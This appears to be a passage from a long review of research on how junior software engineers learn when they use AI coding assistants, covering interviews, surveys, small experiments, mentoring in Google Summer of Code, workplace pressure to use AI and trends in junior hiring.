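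Three out of 75 probably understates how much these engineers learn from AI, because the question was about completing a task, not about learning. The counts also add up to 75, so the researchers apparently gave each person a single label. One respondent, who used AI both to generate routine code and to explain unfamiliar parts of the codebase, appears in the paper as an example of coding support.

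One of the three tried each task alone, then pasted any error into ChatGPT and asked why it had happened. Theories of learning favour this order, because the engineer makes an attempt before seeing an explanation. Another respondent, whom the researchers put in the quick-result group, wrote: "Ask LLM questions. Get answer. Modify answer to fit the project". Many programmers used Stack Overflow the same way in 2015. Whether someone learns this way depends on how much thought they put into modifying the answer, which the respondent didn't describe.

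Many of the engineers had taught themselves to use these tools at work. Forty-one either left the question about their university courses blank or said the courses had covered AI models barely, only in theory or not at all. When asked which skills they relied on to use AI well, 44 described critical thinking, 27 mentioned checking the output and 23 mentioned debugging. In the Trio experiment, programmers with an assistant fell furthest behind in debugging, so some juniors may get less practice at a skill they need to supervise AI.

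### Thirteen interns and juniors in Brazil

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) covers a much smaller group in much more detail. Bastos and Ribeiro analysed interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, mostly from around the state of Pernambuco, whom they found through personal contacts and LinkedIn. The participants had been in their roles from four months to about two years.

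The early-career engineers still used documentation, forums and colleagues, but most turned to AI before Google or Stack Overflow. They liked getting an answer to their exact question. One junior had practically stopped reading documentation except for very specific problems. An intern compared AI to a tutor who gives each person a different answer.

Bastos and Ribeiro found that participants' most common rule was to use AI when they could check the result. Deadlines and difficulty mattered less. A junior at a large technology company said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". Participants tended to delegate page layouts, simple database operations, tests and half-remembered syntax. They kept architecture, business rules and work that spanned several codebases for themselves.

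Two people described what happened when they broke the rule. One used AI to connect a program to Google Maps without understanding how the connection worked, and still felt uneasy after a colleague reviewed it. Another, working on a financial project, let AI write a business rule they didn't know well. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo the operations.

The interviews suggest that juniors didn't always follow this rule. Participants also said that AI let them finish tasks in languages they hadn't mastered and use libraries they had never tried. One junior did the reverse of the rule, working with familiar libraries himself and handing unfamiliar ones to AI. If juniors followed the rule strictly, AI would do little harm to their learning, because they would delegate only what they already knew and work through anything new by hand.

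The rule also depends on what people count as checking. In the encoding example, one engineer might check only that the file loads, while another also checks that the names look right. A junior engineer can follow the rule sincerely and still miss a mistake they don't know how to look for.

The rule extends beyond juniors. In its annual survey, Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools. The most common of the six answers, chosen by 48%, was that they trusted it when they could easily verify it.

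### "Much more forgettable"

Most of the 13 thought they learned less deeply from AI than from reading, searching and making mistakes. A junior with eight months in the role said that what he learned from AI was "much more forgettable" than what he would have learned by making a mistake and going to Stack Overflow. He expected that he would never program as well as people who had grown up without AI. An intern suggested that the faster an answer comes, "the less our mind needs to prioritize storing that information". This is close to Bjork and Bjork's theory that people gain less lasting memory from information they can already access easily.

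Others worried about losing persistence or independence. One woman thought that spending a long time reading articles and debugging had taught people that some problems can't be solved quickly. An intern felt "capable of anything" with AI and joked about sending a rocket to NASA, but added, "without it, no".

When asked whether AI creates dependence, nearly all the interviewees said it does in general, but not for them. One junior described colleagues as "hostage to a prompt" but said he used AI to explain things and to learn. Only two admitted to being dependent themselves. One feared feeling lost in complex situations, and the other said even switching assistants would wreck him.

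The people who denied it may have been right, since careful users may be more willing to talk to a researcher about AI. But an engineer who always has an assistant open has few chances to find out what they can do without one. In the school experiment in Turkey, students who had practised with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse in the exam.

The participants described four ways of protecting their learning:

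- reviewing everything before accepting it
- refusing to use code they didn't understand
- asking the assistant for reasons and arguing with its suggestions
- practising without AI, for example by solving programming puzzles or doing some tasks by hand

Practising without AI leaves more work to the engineer than reviewing does, because the engineer has to produce the answer rather than only recognise a good one. The intern who liked to spend extra time on review also believed that asking AI for something and merely reviewing it creates dependence. He may have been distinguishing between working out why the code took a certain approach and just looking it over. An interviewer can't easily tell which kind of review someone does day to day.

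Bastos and Ribeiro found that people with very little experience used these defences too, including one who had been an intern for four months. They conclude that companies can teach the defences from the start. That is reasonable advice, but the interviews don't show that the defences work, because nobody measured the 13 interviewees' skills.

The paper's main argument is that juniors face what it calls the formative paradox. They need good judgement to check AI's output, but they used to build that judgement by writing and debugging the kind of code they now delegate. How serious this problem is depends on whether people can also develop judgement by reading and questioning code, which the interviews can't establish.

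The study has other weaknesses. One researcher did all the analysis. The paper says all 13 participants used AI in their daily work, but later describes one who didn't use it at work. The researchers also treat the last four interviews as a check on their categories, because those interviews required no new ones. But they had set a rule against adding categories unless the existing ones failed, which made that result more likely.

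### Earlier accounts

Al Haque and colleagues heard similar concerns in 2024, when assistants were much weaker. Of their 128 survey respondents, 36 had at most two years of professional experience and another 53 had two to five. Nearly all (119) used AI to learn new technologies, but 94 worried about relying on it too much, 88 about gaps in their knowledge and 87 about weaker problem-solving.

In the interviews, one person with a year's experience compared AI to the calculator, which had ended the habit of mental arithmetic. Others pointed out that beginners don't know what to ask. An assistant answers the question it is asked, and one engineer complained that this was not the same as "delivering a session on one topic". A documentation page on `read_csv`, by contrast, also covers arguments the reader never thought to ask about.

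One developer with three years' experience reversed the usual order by asking ChatGPT for practice problems, solving them, and only then asking for its solutions to compare with his or her own. The developer got the benefit of producing an answer and also saw a second approach.

Al Haque and colleagues suggest that people may gain more from AI when they want to learn about a technology than when they just need it to work in a project. One participant said that in the second case, the direct steps AI gives led people to do less research of their own. Programmers who searched the web for a quick fix could skip that research too.

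*Novice Developers' Perspectives on Adopting LLMs for Software Development* (Ferino, Hoda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 studies published between April 2022 and June 2025. The participants were students or developers with at most two years' experience, and most studies used students. In 25 studies, participants reported benefits for learning, such as personalised explanations and examples. In 31, they reported losing opportunities to learn, for example by copying code without understanding it.

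These counts show how many studies contained each kind of comment, and the same study can appear in both. They don't measure how many people made each comment or how much those people gained or lost, so they don't establish that harm is more common than benefit. Participants in some studies also liked being able to ask basic questions without bothering a colleague or feeling judged. Asking such questions may help them fill gaps in their knowledge that they would otherwise have hidden.

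Participants in six of the studies advised beginners to use AI only after trying and failing to find a solution themselves. This fits well with research on the generation effect, although beginners can waste a lot of time if they never decide when to stop.

People also tend to describe themselves as careful users of AI. Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, surveyed 131 software professionals with varied experience. Only a minority described pasting in AI's code directly. Most said they modified it, asked for explanations or used AI for ideas while writing the code themselves. Many probably do work this way, but few professionals would volunteer that they paste code without reading it.

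### What people can report about their own learning

Engineers can tell researchers about motives that logs don't record. A log might show that someone asked an assistant about a library, but not that they were embarrassed to ask a colleague or thought the library wasn't worth learning. These motives matter because an engineer who chooses not to memorise a rarely used command hasn't necessarily lost anything.

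Even reports of simple habits can be wrong. Some of the GitHub users Baltes and Diehl surveyed said their code didn't come from Stack Overflow when it probably did. Ferino and colleagues list 16 studies that acknowledge self-reported data as a limitation and four that acknowledge errors of memory. Bastos and Ribeiro warn that their participants may have described behaving more deliberately than they do.

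People are even worse at judging how much they have learned. They usually overrate learning that felt easy, as in the keystroke experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe. Juniors who call their AI lessons shallow are going against that tendency, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they have also heard a lot of public worry about AI and thinking, and may be repeating it. Researchers still need to test engineers without help to find out whether they learn less with AI, and how much less.

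### Remembering Stack Overflow

The junior engineer who found AI's lessons forgettable was comparing them with making a mistake and then going to Stack Overflow. The comparison varies both the source of help and whether a mistake came first. The engineer may have learned mostly from the mistake, and people can also make mistakes before asking an assistant.

Memory also biases engineers in favour of the older method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer forgets 80 of every 100 lessons within a year, whatever their source. The 20 Stack Overflow lessons that remain all seem durable, because the engineer has forgotten the other 80. Last week's AI answers haven't had a year to fade, so the engineer can still notice forgetting some of them. Stack Overflow would seem the better way to learn, even if the engineer learned equally well from both.

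The Brazilian participants had little professional experience from before ChatGPT. None had been in their current role for more than about two years, and the interviews reflect conditions in 2025 and 2026, so most of them probably started their first software job after ChatGPT was released. They may have used Stack Overflow as students, when they had more time and were learning the basics. Otherwise, they know about that era from older colleagues, the ones who learned enough to stay in the profession.

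Researchers can idealise the past as well. Al Haque and colleagues contrast today's habit of starting work and asking AI when stuck with an older pattern, in which developers first learned from documentation and other people. They cite two works for this, but in one of them, a 2009 study by Brandt and colleagues, the students often ran a tutorial's code before reading its text.

A small experiment could test the junior's claim more fairly. Each time participants met an unfamiliar error, they would try to fix it for ten minutes, then toss a coin to choose between Stack Overflow and an assistant. A month later, they would try to fix similar errors without help. Everyone would have struggled first, so a difference in the results would come from the source of the answer and how people used it, not from the initial mistake or what they happened to remember.

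## How the workplace shapes learning on the job

Employers set deadlines, choose tools, assign tasks to juniors and decide whether a more experienced colleague reads their code. An engineer at work may therefore not have ten minutes to struggle with an error before getting help, or be free to choose between Stack Overflow and an assistant. Most of the evidence on how employers' decisions affect learning comes from interviews. Senior engineers interviewed say that AI now answers many of the basic questions juniors used to ask, but some also find it harder to tell what a junior understands.

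### Company rules and personal habits

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied 20 engineers in the United States and Canada in the summer of 2025. Five seniors described the judgment they had gained through experience and rated realistic tasks that called for it. Ten juniors with at most a year of full-time work then attempted the chosen task in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Five other seniors then read the juniors' code and prompts.

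Feng and colleagues conclude that company policy limits engineers' control over their work with AI more than personal preference does. Some participants could use only approved tools. Three senior engineers at financial technology companies said their employers didn't allow agents, while three other participants had to use particular AI tools regularly. Sixteen of the 20 participants said their companies encouraged AI use.

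Two juniors with identical habits could therefore get different practice at different companies. But Feng and colleagues' debugging task shows that juniors with the same tools can still follow their own habits. The juniors had 30 minutes to fix three bugs in a web application that froze without showing an error message. One bug made a page redraw itself endlessly. Everyone had the same editor and could either let the agent change the code or only ask it questions.

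Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. The junior who fixed none had hesitated to rely on the agent, asked about concepts instead, and later thought they should have used the agent more. Another fixed all three with the agent, then went back to ask how the fix worked and took notes. A third fixed two bugs in seven minutes and said they normally go on Instagram while an agent works. The study didn't compare similar juniors under different company rules, so it can't show whether rules or habits matter more for learning.

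The juniors' average rating of their ability to code without AI also fell, from 3.9 out of 5 before the task to 3.3 afterwards. However, there was no comparison group without an agent, and spending half an hour on a silent bug in unfamiliar code might have lowered their confidence even if they hadn't used one.

Four of them said they wouldn't have used AI if they had had much more time. In the Android experiment by Acar and colleagues, participants who could choose their sources likewise pasted more from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

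### Pressure to use AI

In November 2026, Hale's *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* reported that developers were using AI to keep their managers happy. The report almost certainly describes a survey by the software company Adaptavist, which Woollacott (2026) covered in *'Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology'* on the same day. Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, had already given the main figures in October:

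- 52% used AI more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations.
- 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work.
- 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance.
- 37% worried that they could lose their job if they didn't use it.

The 52% figure doesn't support the claim in Sugue's article that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. The 52% would also include a developer who needs an assistant ten times a day and uses it twelve times. The figures cover developers in general, not just juniors, though Woollacott reports that respondents complained of too few chances to learn hands-on.

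A target for AI use could harm learning or leave it unchanged, depending on what the company counts. A junior can meet a target for the number of requests by asking for explanations. If the company counts lines of generated code, having an agent rewrite twenty files adds far more to the total than asking a careful question about one function, so the target encourages delegation.

Shorter deadlines are probably a harder obstacle to learning. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a software professional said that management expected features "way faster because 'we have AI now'". Another said, "I don't have enough time to learn new concepts in depth." A designer quoted in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* had been told to use agents for broad changes across a codebase and saw no way to evaluate that much code. These people chose to speak, so their complaints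 don't show how common the pressure is. But an engineer who has no time to read an agent's changes can't learn much from them, even if they want to.

### Working with a colleague or with Copilot

Programmers have long learned from each other by pair programming, in which two people work at one computer. Welter, Schneider and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Transfer in AI Pair Programming*, tested whether an AI assistant could replace the second person. They randomly assigned 19 computer science students at Saarland University in Germany to work in pairs without AI (six pairs) or alone with GitHub Copilot (seven students). Everyone had 45 minutes to complete missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines.

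The researchers recorded what the students said, asking those with Copilot to think aloud. They then looked for episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and judged how each one ended. They counted "I get it" as understanding and "If GitHub Copilot says so, it'll be right" as accepting the answer on trust.

| | Pairs | Alone with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per session | 35 | 18 |
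| Ended in understanding | 62% | 58% |
| Accepted on trust | 12% | 28% |
| Lost when talk moved to something else | 13% | 2% |
| Concerned the code being written | 61% | 84% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 22 episodes of understanding per session for a pair and 10 for a student with Copilot. But a pair uses two people's time, so if the two students split the episodes equally, each gets about 11, nearly the same as the student with Copilot. The pair does better per person if students also learn by explaining, which the research on producing answers suggests they do.

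Pairs also discussed a wider range of topics. About 16% of their episodes were about the programming language and 10% about the task, compared with 4% and 2% of episodes with Copilot. A colleague might mention a keyboard shortcut or a better approach that nobody had asked about, although such remarks may be why pairs lost track of more questions.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to a junior working beside a senior, because the pairs were fellow students. That version of Copilot mostly offered code suggestions and had no chat window, so students couldn't easily ask it questions. Welter and colleagues also judged understanding from what students said during the experiment, not from a later test, and people tend to say less when they are alone.

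### Fewer questions for seniors

At work, junior engineers often have to choose between asking an AI assistant and asking a busy colleague. One junior in Feng and colleagues' study said that senior engineers usually had no time for a thorough code review. A senior recalled being criticised by a previous employer for asking colleagues too many questions, and said they now ask AI instead much of the time. Participants in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026) described AI as a tutor on demand, but still thought senior developers essential for a final check.

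Juniors who ask coworkers fewer basic questions can have more time to ask them more useful ones. Two juniors in Feng and colleagues' study said they used the time AI saved to discuss design with coworkers, particularly problems with no single right answer. Coworkers can answer some of these questions better than an assistant can. Another junior asked colleagues why the team had made particular decisions, because the reasons were often not written down.

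But senior engineers also learn from basic questions what a junior doesn't know. If the engineer with the encoding error asks a senior colleague what byte 0xd1 means, the colleague learns that the engineer has never come across encodings. The colleague can explain them, and might add that the supplier will switch to UTF-8 next month. If the engineer asks an assistant instead, the colleague sees only a correct line of code, and nobody warns the engineer before the next file arrives in UTF-8.

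The problem isn't new, since an engineer who quietly copied the line from Stack Overflow would have hidden the same gap. Two senior engineers in the study compared the danger of AI with that of Stack Overflow, and one used to ask juniors whether they had read the whole answer before copying the code. But AI can also answer questions about the company's own code, so more gaps can now go unnoticed.

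One senior had also noticed that, in the questions they still asked, juniors now reported that something didn't work without offering any theory of why. This is one person's impression, and seniors have probably always complained about juniors' questions. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of professional developers, raises the related possibility that developers will turn to AI for feedback before asking their colleagues. The study didn't measure this, but identifies it as something to watch.

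### When working code shows less about its author

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google Summer of Code, shows the problem of hidden gaps most clearly. In the programme, volunteer mentors guide newcomers who are paid to contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The researchers read messages sent to the mentors' mailing list between ChatGPT's release and March 2026 and found 15 discussions about AI and mentoring. They then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators with differing views of AI.

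The mentors could no longer judge what newcomers knew from their work. One chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an answer written by AI. Mentors spent more time checking and had less left for teaching. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't handle the extra work.

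Working code is weaker evidence of understanding when newcomers use AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all newcomers understand encodings. Without AI, 90% of those who understand them submit a working fix, as do 50% of those who don't, some by pasting from Stack Overflow. A mentor who sees a working fix can be 64% confident that its author understands encodings (45 / 70). With AI, the shares rise to 95% and 90%, and the mentor's confidence falls to 51%, barely above the 50% it would be before seeing the fix.

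The mentor can then ask the engineer to explain the fix. If 90% of engineers who understand their fix can explain it in conversation, and 20% of those who don't can bluff, a good explanation raises the mentor's confidence that the engineer understands to 83%. If the mentor asks in writing, an AI assistant can supply the explanation. If 80% of those who don't understand their fix can send a convincing explanation this way, the mentor's confidence rises only to 54%. Asking in conversation is therefore a much better check than asking in a comment on the code.

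Xing and colleagues make a similar point about rules. To enforce a ban on AI-written code, an organisation has to know whether AI wrote it, which mentors found close to impossible, but it can enforce a rule that contributors understand their code by asking them about it. One mentor had newcomers explain why they had taken a particular approach and how they had tested it. Such a conversation may also teach the newcomer something. Requiring people to disclose AI use can slow review. One mentor, who ran extra tests after a disclosure, estimated that review took 20% to 30% longer.

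Not every mentor saw a decline. One thought AI helped newcomers ask more nuanced questions, and another used it to prepare introductory material and answer questions faster. The researchers interviewed no newcomers, so their evidence about newcomers' learning is limited to what mentors could see. The programme's mentors also receive applications from strangers around the world, whereas senior engineers at a company usually know their juniors and can talk to them every day. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme.

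### When seniors do the junior work

Juniors can also lose practice without using an assistant themselves, if seniors use AI for tasks they once delegated. Yu and Moon (2026) call this absorption in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*. They interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience, and the eight they call juniors were students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started work.

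A start-up founder said his company had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 with "no impact whatsoever". He asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" Yet he had begun his own career as a part-time developer who wrote code as told, debugged every day and tested whatever came back. He also said that nobody had a solution to the serious problem of who would become the next senior engineers.

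His company's experience is little evidence about the long run, because he spoke within nine months of the cuts, when the remaining senior staff still had all the skill they had built up earlier. In the economic models of training, too, output can rise at first while fewer people learn from the best experts.

A senior engineer at a large company disagreed. He said he could now do most of the work juniors used to do, but juniors there still did much the same work as before and learned much the same things. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training at large companies may protect junior tasks, while start-ups give work to whoever can do it fastest. This explanation is tentative, as they acknowledge, because it rests mainly on two people.

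Some seniors expected new hires to have hands-on experience, but the students said university no longer reliably provided it. One student had tried to do his assignments on his own, until everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores. Companies may therefore need to teach more of the basics while having less simple work for new hires to learn from.

### Junior hiring

People who never get a junior job lose far more workplace learning than those who get one and use AI badly. Stack Overflow's *AI vs Gen Z* (2025) cites a Stanford study that found that by July 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings had since risen 15%, but that senior and AI-related roles led the recovery.

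AI is only one possible cause. Yu and Moon note that conditions for entry-level workers in jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain much of the fall. In South Korea, employment rules and wages that rarely fall make it easier to stop hiring than to cut existing staff, so newcomers bear most of any cutback, whatever its cause.

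Employers' expectations give limited support to the idea that AI matters. In a 2025 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 18% of respondents expected fewer junior hires over the next year and 10% expected fewer senior hires.

A fall in hiring also complicates studies of how juniors learn. If companies hire only the strongest candidates, the average junior could look more skilled than before even if each one learns less at work. A study of employed juniors would leave out the candidates who weren't hired.

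### What organisations have tried

Companies and open-source projects have tried several ways to protect learning, and researchers have proposed others:

| Measure | Who used or proposed it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small first tasks that grow into open problems | A team at a mid-sized Korean company | One senior's account |
| Explaining one's code in review | Some mentors in Google Summer of Code | Mentors' accounts |
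| Reviewing selected prompts with the code | Proposed by Feng and colleagues | Five seniors' comments on ten juniors' prompts |
| Coding live without AI | Some Google Summer of Code organisations, to select applicants | Mentors' accounts |

The Korean team's newcomers start by correcting something like a missing full stop in a live product. They submit the change for review and release it to customers. The task teaches almost nothing about programming, but it takes the newcomer through every step that a larger change will need. Later tasks come without instructions, and eventually the team asks newcomers to find a problem and try to solve it. An AI agent could add the full stop in seconds, so the team has to value the task for what the newcomer learns.

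Feng and colleagues propose that juniors submit two or three important prompts with their code, along with a short explanation in their own words. Seniors who tried reading prompts noticed things they might have missed from the code alone. One saw a "prompting spiral", in which a junior kept asking for fixes without reading the results. But another senior compared scrutinising prompts to questioning people's use of Stack Overflow. Juniors may also stop asking the assistant basic questions if they know a senior will read them, which would remove one of its main advantages.

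Yu and Moon point to other professions as precedents for work without AI. The US aviation regulator urges airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually, and licensed nuclear operators must train regularly in simulators. These measures mainly preserve skills that people already have, whereas junior engineers still have to acquire theirs.

None of these studies tested whether a measure improved what juniors could later do without help. The experiments on learning Trio without an assistant and on giving people feedback about their AI use offer some indirect support for such measures, but neither tested a company policy.

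A proper test would need many juniors. By a common rule of thumb, each of two groups needs about 16 / d² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. That means 64 juniors per group for an effect of 0.5 and 400 for an effect of 0.2. Juniors who share a reviewer also tend to get similar results, which raises the required numbers further. Most companies would have to pool their results with others.

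Companies could also give juniors more time. In the earlier toy model, an engineer who delegates to AI spends 40 minutes on each of fifteen tasks and gets a learning score of 6. If the manager allows 50 minutes a task, the engineer finishes twelve tasks, a fifth fewer, but can do 73% of the reasoning instead of 40%, which raises the score by nearly half, to 8.8. The company loses the output immediately, while the benefit may take years to appear and could go to a rival that hires the engineer.
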